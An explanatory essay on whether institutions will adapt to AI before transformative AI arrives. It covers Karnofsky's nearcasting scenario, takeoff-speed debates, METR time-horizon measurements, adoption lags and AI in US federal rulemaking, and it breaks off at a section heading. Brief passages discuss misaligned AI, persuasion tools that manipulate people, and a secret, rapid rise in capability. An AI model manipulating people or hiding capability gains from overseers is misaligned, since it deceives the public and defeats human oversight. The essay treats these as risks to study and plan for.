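# How AI may change governments, companies and public knowledge before transformative AI arrives

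## What do plans for advanced AI assume about institutions?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by automating most scientific and technical research. Nobody has built it yet, but researchers, officials and AI companies are writing plans for it. The plans cover which tests a developer should run before releasing such a system, when a government should step in, and how rival companies might agree to slow down. They depend on institutions. A ministry has to read the test results, a company board has to accept the delay, and the public has to believe someone's account of what is happening. Many of the plans assume that these institutions will work much as they do now, although they are already adopting AI.

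Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the related term "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His term describes the system, whereas "transformative" describes what happens to the world, so powerful AI might exist for some time before it changed how, for example, a tax office runs. Amodei rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world instantly.

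The decisive period is the months or years in which developers build transformative AI and first use it. Many people who work on the subject expect choices made then to have the largest and least reversible effects. One such choice would be whether a company releases a system that can do the work of a whole research laboratory.

Institutional capacity is how much an organisation can find out, decide and carry out with the staff, money and authority it has. A regulator with thirty inspectors who can legally enter a data centre may well have more capacity than one with three hundred who must ask permission to enter. Decision speed is the time from someone noticing a problem to a binding decision on it. If the regulator's staff use AI to draft an order in an afternoon instead of two weeks, but the board that signs orders still meets once a quarter, decision speed hardly changes.

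Finally, epistemics covers how people and organisations work out what is true and whom to trust. A minister has an epistemic problem if she gets conflicting briefings about a dangerous AI model from the company that built it and an outside tester. So does a voter who wonders whether a video of that minister is real.

### Nearcasting and the Magma scenario

Holden Karnofsky turned the habit of holding the world fixed into an explicit method in *AI strategy nearcasting*, published on 25 August 2022. He cofounded and ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and had moved to Anthropic by the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

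He wanted to know which actions, including grants, would make advanced AI go well, but many actions that help under one theory of the future do harm under another. For example, people who mostly fear a reckless developer want everyone to slow down, while people who mostly fear the wrong developer winning want the right one to hurry. Choosing between these approaches requires some idea of how serious the threat is from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. That is hard to estimate because the technology may be decades away and nobody can describe what the world will be like by then.

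In a nearcast, the analyst assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's, perhaps soon and by something like today's methods, and then works out what people should do. This avoids having to predict how the world will have changed by then. Karnofsky took the name from "nowcasting", as when the website FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if it took place that day. The analogy is loose because a nearcaster may never get a result to check the method against, whereas an election forecaster soon does.

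Karnofsky called the benefits of nearcasting speculative. A nearcast gives analysts a starting point, from which they can ask which expected changes would alter the advice. If they repeat the exercise every few years, they can see how their conclusions change and perhaps learn from it. He thought this feedback loop was better than most of those available, though still not "good". He also expected parts of any nearcast to look rather silly in hindsight.

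He then worked through a scenario about one company, Magma, a name he took from an earlier analysis by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to think they can build transformative AI within about a year. They train their models with what Cotra called human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a very wide range of work until it becomes good at earning the thumbs up. Nobody can say much about what goes on inside the model. Magma either has a clear lead or has rivals about as careful as itself, so it can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor releasing a similar, less safe one in the meantime.

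The remaining condition is that other changes since today are "fairly minimal", which Karnofsky defines loosely. He allows many new commercial uses of AI and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy. He rules out AI that fully automates science, AI that could give one actor a decisive advantage over everyone else, and economic growth above 30% a year, which he puts very roughly at ten times the current world rate. Institutions could change a good deal within these limits. For example, a government could have AI systems write the first draft of every regulation in a year when the economy grew by 3%. But the scenario as he first lays it out includes hardly anyone besides Magma and its competitors, so a reader is likely to assume that ministries and newspapers are the same as today's.

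In Karnofsky's scenario, transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks like today's. Nearly all the change would then have to come in a rush afterwards, which people in the field call a fast takeoff. Karnofsky called this "a key way in which reality is likely to differ from the scenario". He expected the transition to go much faster than most people imagine, but not quite that fast.

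He kept the scenario anyway, partly because it is easy to think about. If the world around the company stays the same, the company faces a few large, obvious decisions, such as whether to deploy the system or hold it back. In a more gradual world, it might decide twenty times a year whether to release something slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than what was already on the market. He also reasoned that if transformative AI comes very soon, less else will have changed by then and planners will have had less time to react, so thinking in advance is most useful in the worlds that a nearcast fits best. Later pieces in his series covered how Magma could reduce the risk of misalignment and what it should do with safe systems once it had them. Other researchers reused the scenario in their own work on alignment.

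### "Present reality + AGI"

In December 2025, Lizka Vaintrob complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that discussion of AI risk often seems to take for granted a "normal" world that earlier AI systems have not really transformed. She calls this picture "present reality + AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She thinks this assumption is a bad bet. If it is wrong, most of today's preparation could be nearly useless, or at least far less useful than it might have been. People may then wish they had prepared for inadequate governments or a sudden abundance of political will, or had learned how to run very large automated research projects.

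Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that the order in which AI's large effects arrive should guide planners at least as much as the expected date does. Early effects change who holds power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, and these changes affect which later actions will work. Only one of the three possible sequences sketched in the paper leaves the main decision-making institutions much as they are until AGI arrives.

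The two sides are closer than the tone suggests. Karnofsky assumed an unchanged world partly because it is easier to picture, and Forethought suspects that this scenario gets too much attention for the same reason. Karnofsky also said that he was making an assumption, explained where it would probably fail and planned to relax it later. Vaintrob's criticism applies more to people who adopted the scenario without saying that it was an assumption. It is hard to say how many people did this, because Vaintrob is giving an impression of the field when she writes "often seems to assume", and testing it would require checking the plans one by one.

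### From what AI can do to what an organisation achieves

Whether institutions have changed is at least partly a matter of fact, but people who argue about it tend to offer evidence for one thing as if it were evidence for another. Four things need keeping apart:

- capability: what an AI system can do;
- use: how many people use it, and how much;
- reorganisation: what an organisation changes around it, such as who drafts, who checks, who signs and where the budget goes;
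- results: what the organisation then achieves that it did not achieve before.

The time between AI being able to do a task and institutions having reorganised around that ability is the adoption lag.

In late 2026 the best models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports both figures from new measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

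If the whole field kept up that pace, task length would double between six and seven times, growing about a hundredfold, over 24 months, the longest delay open to Magma. That is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the world doesn't change in the meantime.

Both headline figures need careful reading, though. Someone who asks for a recipe and someone who drafts a law each add one to a count of weekly users. The count can also rise faster than any organisation could reorganise. OpenAI said it first reached a billion weekly users in August 2026 and was citing 1.2 billion by late September, Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

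METR explains its measure of task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-5, a model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

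A time horizon of one working day would not mean that AI could take over a day of a person's job. METR gives several reasons. The people who set the human times were new to each project, like a new hire, and someone who already knew it would be quicker. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and have no set answers.

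METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, also found models falling short in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). She tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, on office tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

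Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work to argue that the tasks AI can manage in practice are far shorter than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap grows each month. Part of that gap may come from a changing mix of tasks. OpenAI warns that its staff may give agents different work as the models improve, and if that work is harder, the measured success rate will understate the models' improvement.

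OpenAI is also the best place to study how AI capabilities lead to results, because an AI company should have a very short adoption lag. Its staff build the tools, and a computer can check much of their work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in March 2026 and 46% in October.

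Use grew much faster than that. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agent time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

The research process has changed less evenly. Agents succeed at 79% of the monitoring of training runs but only 25% of the coding for the systems that serve models to users, and most of the main ideas behind new models still come from people. The same article reports OpenAI's estimate that frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate, from late 2024 onwards, is 14 points a year.

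Machine labour thus grew elevenfold, while progress became about 17% faster. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap, the two versions of the index may differ, and use rose so steeply in the autumn that models built with its help are unlikely to have shown up in the figures yet. Still, nobody could have calculated the 17% from the agents' success rate.

The results look larger at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha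 puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR gave the polls very little weight, partly because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. A researcher who writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait just as long for the computers to run it. Outsiders have to take even METR's estimate largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

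## Will AI change institutions before the decisive period begins?

The answer depends on when institutions reorganise around AI and when developers build transformative AI. If transformative AI comes first, a plan that assumes today's ministries and company boards may work tolerably well, however much those bodies change afterwards. People who disagree about the answer sometimes disagree about only one of these dates.

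### The continuity argument

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, made the best-known case for early change in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will build very powerful AI before anyone builds extremely powerful AI. He also argued that the worse version would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims are right, the strongest systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. Christiano thought some colleagues instead pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

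He also proposed a test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the present rate of roughly 3% it takes more than twenty years. So "slow" is rather misleading, and it's hard to see how a tax authority could go through four such years without changing. Yet growth in those years would still be below the limit in Karnofsky's nearcast.

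The second step is the weaker one. In an online debate about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, granted that every invention has precursors but denied that they need to matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was just a Flyer that went 80% slower. Usefulness often begins at a threshold, so a design with 95% of the final technology may have almost none of its effect. Yudkowsky put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, below the threshold for transforming society.

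Language models have since partly supported Christiano's view, as companies have sold one imperfect version after another. But world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, so his test is still unresolved. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Continuous progress can also be quick. In a forecast discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson predicts that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, which is less than one American presidential term.

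Even a longer run-up might not show in the economic figures until near the end. The blog post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and the rest. As an invented example, suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total growth is then about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. The AI part grows at the same rate throughout, but a finance ministry that watched only total growth would get about a year's warning.

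### Effects that might come early

Institutions could also change without any surge in growth. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that persuasion software could become powerful well before general AI does, because persuading somebody doesn't require every human ability. Weak versions already existed, such as the feeds that choose what news people see. He also imagined a "coach" that would read your conversation with someone and tell you what to say next. Past propagandists had to wait a long time for noisy signs of whether their methods worked, whereas software could learn from millions of conversations at once. The advantage wouldn't have to be large. The Center on Long-Term Risk version of the essay includes the example of a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed.

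Kokotajlo called all of this speculative. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, so collective reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse. He thought the damage would be mostly indirect. A society that is worse at noticing and solving problems will also be worse at noticing and solving those that involve AI, and planners who expect that should choose different policies.

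In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that institutions take their shape from how difficult or expensive it is to find information, strike bargains, and monitor and enforce the results. If AI changes this dramatically, arrangements that made sense in the early twentieth century may stop making sense. For example, cities used to license taxis because passengers had no other way to judge a driver, but ride-sharing apps replaced much of that with ratings and tracking. New York's taxi commission didn't have to change for taxis' share of trips there to fall from about 90% to about 10% in five years, on his figures.

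Hammond then imagines what happens if the US government changes little or not at all. By 2032–2035, regulators can no longer keep track of the economy, and machine-written material floods some of them, much as a denial-of-service attack floods a website with requests until it fails. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitrators. New medicines pile up at the drug regulator, so patients turn to grey markets. In his story, superintelligence is still about ten years away at that point. He presents the dates as informed speculation. He expects countries with more trusted governments and ministerial systems to reform their civil services instead.

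In his scenario, an agency can keep its staff, procedures and legal powers unchanged and still matter much less, because the activity it was supposed to govern has moved elsewhere. A planner who checked only whether the agency still existed would miss this.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, complain that authors who speculate about AGI treat it as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind. The complaint doesn't fit Hammond very well, since he expects other institutions to take over and much of what he describes is grim. But his story does rely on a long chain of social reactions, and people have forecast those badly. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call its predictions about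 the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened as predicted by September 2025, while the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers.

### Three sequences

Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oliver Sourbut sketch three paths in their Forethought paper on the order of AI's effects. Each path leaves institutions in a different condition when the decisive period begins.

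On the first path, the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid rise in capability, driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Extremely advanced agents then appear in a world whose ministries and legislatures are much like today's. If planners knew they were on this path, they would do best to prepare for automating safety research, and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown to give them more time during the dangerous months. They could leave most other problems until superintelligent AI could help.

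In the turbocharged economy scenario, AI systems take on increasingly large tasks across many industries, and research speeds up everywhere but still needs people. By the time AGI arrives, society has learned by trial and error how to handle autonomous agents of roughly human ability. There are more billionaires, and many people have lost their jobs. AI is a much bigger political issue than it is now, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may hold power. A plan that names a particular agency or relies on a particular coalition could be out of date before anyone uses it.

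If epistemics come first, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. The paper compares it to infrastructure, which works in the background and supports other activities. Officials who used the right systems would understand their strategic situation far better than anyone can today and could avoid major blunders. Large-scale deliberation and agreement might become feasible. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues would therefore lay the groundwork for ambitious coordination now and put less weight on plans that depend on today's ways of making collective decisions. But the same infrastructure could mislead people on a huge scale. A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's forum post worried that an authoritarian government might get it first and use it to hold power permanently, without the public learning that it existed. Vaintrob shared the concern.

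The three authors also think it may be possible to influence the order. If better coordination tools would make an intelligence explosion easier to survive, funders could try to speed up their development. They consider the silent path unusually dangerous and suggest avoiding it where possible.

In late 2026 there are signs of more than one path. OpenAI's agents do some of its research, as on the first path, and many people use chatbots to find things out, as on the third. Different institutions may also be on different paths. For example, a newspaper could have lost half its readers to chatbots while AI has changed nothing at the planning department in the same city.

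### Why adoption may be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations take a long time to absorb anything new, and that better models won't speed this up much. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. The last is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of not modernising it are clearly enormous.

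*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will come slowly, even if capabilities keep rising fast and even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, because the obstacles lie outside the systems. It still expects substantial change, comparing AI to electricity, and it calls the social effects over the next three to five years unpredictable.

The economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric power in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s. Around 1900, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to supply half.

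The delay had a lot to do with buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The big improvement came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with the machines laid out in the order of the work. But that required a new factory, and owners whose old ones still ran had good reason to wait. Similarly, a ministry that gives its staff a chatbot but leaves every approval step in place has adopted a new technology without reorganizing the work around it.

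Early use of AI can be shallow. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to AI making each of those hours about 25% more productive. The figures predate the current models, and working hours are a less useful measure now that agents can work for hours without a person.

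*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, rejects much of this and disputes that concern about safety could delay the use of advanced AI for decades. The same group produced AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies reach superintelligence within a few years. The comparison with factories is also open to doubt because AI reaches people through computers they already own. Hammond expects that models will eventually watch employees at work and learn their routines, which would remove much of the cost of fitting AI into an organisation. That would speed up the stage that held electricity back, though it wouldn't change a law that requires a human signature.

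The two camps nevertheless agree about the near future. Five people signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), including Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on AI 2027. All five expected early 2029 to look "basically like it does today", with people still doing most jobs. They expected AI to spread gradually until somebody built "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that if this happened within a decade, the world would no longer be normal at all.

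The AI 2027 team agreed about 2029 "only barely", as their median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035. In a footnote to the Asterisk statement, they added that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, especially if the last stretch took a long time. The statement described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool, unable to work by itself for long periods. That description has aged quickly, since METR was measuring week-long tasks a year later.

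Slow adoption lets planners count on today's institutions only if transformative AI also comes soon. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe it will. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years, which would give institutions decades to change before the decisive period, if it comes at all.

### If AI companies automate their own research first

In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that regulation and reluctance hold weaker AI back until much stronger AI arrives. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he wrote, and the rest of the delay was "bureaucratic time rather than technology time", so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Similarly, a self-driving car is no use, however well it drives, if officials won't allow it on the road. He therefore expected economic growth to stay near its trend until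 an AI could get past the bureaucracy. He also didn't think alarming events would change how officials worked, because the American drug regulator had carried on at what he considered a leisurely pace during Covid.

AI research largely avoids these obstacles. A company doesn't need a regulator's permission to let a model edit its code, and it can test the result on its own computers. So AI could speed up AI research while a ministry is still deciding which chatbot its staff may use. AI 2027 forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates that research.

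The word "fully" matters because the joint statement accepts that when AI takes over only part of the research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so total progress speeds up only moderately. OpenAI's own numbers fit this, since its agents' work grew far faster than its models' rate of improvement did. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled fits less well.

Christiano again argues from continuity. Before an AI that improves itself quickly, there will be one that improves itself slowly, and it will have effects of its own. The Forethought paper argues that current systems are already close to the kind that could drive large changes outside the laboratory. It accepts that organisations may delay adopting them, but adds that uptake can be swift once a technology is good enough.

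Narayanan and Kapoor think a laboratory can't get that far ahead of the world. Narayanan argues that AI has largely finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Developers would then need to improve their systems in places like hospitals, offices and roads, and the people who run those places would have time to react. This argument probably holds better in some fields than others. It's plausible for nursing, but less so for designing a faster training algorithm, which a computer can score within hours.

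A company could also keep its best systems to itself. All five signatories of the joint statement thought that a rapid, secret rise in capability would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and they wanted governments to watch for one. If companies don't withhold their best systems, the public would probably see at least some of a rapid rise, because AI companies sell models while using them for research. But research could still accelerate within a year or two, and few parliaments could rewrite their procedures in that time.

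### A worked example from US firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. About 18% were using it in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, according to answers to the same question. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve, which is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the remaining non-users become scarce. On such a curve the odds, meaning users divided by non-users, grow by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. That makes the projection easy to do by hand:

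1. In November 2025 the odds were 18/82, or 0.220.
2. In July 2026 they were 22/78, or 0.282, which is 1.285 times as high after eight months.
3. July 2028 is three more eight-month steps away. The odds become 0.282 × 1.285³, or 0.598, and the share of firms is 0.598/1.598, about 37%.
4. July 2035 is 13.5 steps from July 2026. The odds become 0.282 × 1.285^13.5, or about 8.3, and the share is 8.3/9.3, about 89%.

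The curve passes 50% in late 2029. But a logistic curve will go exactly through any two rising points, so the fit gives no evidence that firms are following one. Other assumptions agree with the same two figures and lead elsewhere:

| Assumption | July 2028 | July 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve rising towards 100% | 37% | 89% |
| The same, allowing for rounding in both survey figures | 32–43% | 78–95% |
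| Logistic curve levelling off at 60% of firms | 35% | 58% |
| Straight line | 34% | 76% |

The shape of the curve makes little difference by 2028 but a large difference by 2035. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, and a recession or a new kind of model would add more.

The survey also measures use, which may mean only that one person writes advertisements with a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm takes five years to reorganise around AI after first using it. The share of reorganised firms in July 2028 would then equal the share that used AI in July 2023, which is about 8% on the main curve. In July 2035, the reorganised share would be about 56%.

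Forecasts for the decisive period run from about 2028 to about 2050. In 2025, some AI companies claimed that they would automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. The AI 2027 forecasters' medians range from 2030 to 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Part of the 22-year spread exists because these forecasts cover different events.

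If the decisive period begins in 2028, most American firms will not be using AI by the survey's measure, and very few will have reorganised around it. If it begins in 2035, nearly nine in ten firms will be using AI on the main curve, and slightly more than half will have reorganised, assuming the five-year lag. By 2050, institutions will have had decades of experience with AI under almost any of these assumptions. These estimates don't cover government, because the survey includes only businesses. A ministry may well take longer than a firm, since no competitor can put it out of business, although in Hammond's scenario private companies take over much of its work.

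## How far has AI entered the making of government policy?

The Census survey leaves out governments, so evidence about them has to come from elsewhere. US federal regulations are a good source because the law sets the steps for making them, and agencies must publish much of what they do. A regulation, or rule, is a binding requirement that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it. For example, the Department of Transportation issues rules on gas pipeline safety.

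Agencies now report using or testing AI at several of these steps. They mostly use it to read and sort documents for people to act on, and many of the tools are still pilots. The Transportation Department also wants to use AI to write the rules.

### From evidence to the courtroom

An agency starts by deciding what to regulate and gathering evidence. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revises its national air quality standards, a machine-learning tool ranks the scientific papers that staff will review, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration began experimenting much earlier. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026) recounts that in 2016 the agency used AI to search side-effect reports for unnoticed links between drugs and harms. Skerry wrote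 the memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking.

The Trump administration also wants AI to find rules it can remove. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). An associate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, built a tool called SweetREX for the same purpose and pitched it to the housing department, though Public Citizen says it is unclear whether anyone used it. In January 2026 two House Republicans proposed a law that would require the White House budget office to review existing rules with AI every year. Agencies would still decide what to do about each rule, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026).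 Skerry doubts that agencies need AI to suggest ideas for new rules, because she thinks the main obstacle is corporate and political opposition to finishing them.

Next, officials draft a proposal containing the text of the rule and a preamble that explains the agency's legal authority, evidence and reasons. Repealing a rule generally takes the same procedure as making one, so an administration that wants fewer rules must also write a great deal.

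Important drafts then go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a part of the White House budget office that can send them back for changes. It normally has up to 90 days to review a draft. There is little public evidence that AI is used at this stage, but much of the review happens in private, so outsiders might not know if it were.

After that, the agency publishes the proposal and anyone may comment. A rule can attract hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments, and anyone can now use a chatbot to write more. Several agencies use or test AI to process them. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), an extract from Bloomberg's reporting, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Transportation Department has AI agents that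 categorize comments and detect their sentiment. The EPA is preparing a tool to identify substantive comments.

The last of these is closer to what the law requires, because comments aren't votes. Suppose 40,000 people comment on a rule about train brakes, and one of them, an engineer, notices that the proposed test would damage the brakes. A tool could correctly report that 70% of commenters oppose the rule, and the agency could still miss the engineer's comment, the only one that should have changed the rule.

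The agency must then answer the significant comments. One of the EPA's regional offices, Region 8, is piloting generative AI that summarises comments and drafts replies. The legal group Student Defense suspected that the Education Department was doing something similar and sued for its records in October 2025. According to Student Defense (2026), it sued again in 2026 after the department failed to answer five more requests, two of them about rulemaking. Tara Aida, a law journal symposium contributor cited by Skerry, points out that the procedure treats written replies as a sign that officials have thought about the comments. Replies are a weaker sign of that when officials can produce them without reading the comments.

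Finally, the agency publishes the rule with a full justification, often hundreds of pages long. AI could draft the justification and the cost-benefit analysis too, but Skerry lists these uses mainly as things agencies might do.

Opponents can then take the rule to court. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs rulemaking, requires judges to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) summarises the Supreme Court's test. An agency fails if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

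Agencies lose such cases even when they haven't used AI. In 2026 a judge threw out energy standards for affordable housing partly because the agencies hadn't explained how efficiency gains would make up for higher construction costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden-Era Affordable Housing Energy Standards Voided by Judge* (2026). An appeals court struck down an August 2024 rule on stoves and ovens because the Energy Department had improperly bypassed the usual public comment procedure, KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reported.

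### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's AI model. ProPublica reported on the demonstration in January 2026, using department records and interviews with six staff members. The staff members remembered the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations and that most of a regulation's preamble is "word salad".

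The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the text of the regulation, the part that would become law.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set out the goal of taking a rule from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He thought this was feasible because Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to produce a first draft. According to the meeting notes, he said that the department didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone."

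Ascher takes this as an admission that the department puts speed and volume ahead of quality. Zerzan may have meant that a first draft only has to be good enough for experts to improve, which is how many people use chatbots, although according to the notes he was talking about the rule, not the draft. He did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

The staff who objected said that writing a rule requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and court decisions. A mistake could lead to a lawsuit or to someone's death. The presenter had seemed untroubled that Gemini might make things up, since employees would check its work. One employee concluded that their job would be to proofread Gemini's output. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules.

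The department also has fewer people to do the checking. Its workforce of 57,000 has shrunk by almost 4,000 during Trump's second term, including a loss of more than 100 lawyers, according to federal data that ProPublica cites. Outside specialists had mixed views. Some thought a rule writer could save time by using AI as a closely supervised research assistant. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thought it made sense to try the tools, but "with a lot of skepticism".

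If the plan worked as the presenter described, the people who now write rules would review them instead, so the department would be reorganising its work as well as using new software. It is unclear how much of this has happened. By January, the department had used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee briefed on it, but the rule was still unpublished. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" for a wider federal effort. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that claim, and one of them described it as marketing.

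In July 2026 the deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract. He also said that the department now developed software in about 18 weeks instead of 18 months, and that 80% of staff were exploring uses of AI (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). These are the department's own figures, and "exploring" could mean very little. Digesting comments is also a much more modest use of AI in rulemaking than the one Zerzan had described.

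Nobody outside the department can easily check whether a rule has met the 30-day target. Agencies don't acknowledge using AI in particular rulemakings, according to the abstract of a forthcoming article by Dooling (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). A rule that met the target would still have to go through White House review, public comment and any court challenge.

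### The Environmental Protection Agency

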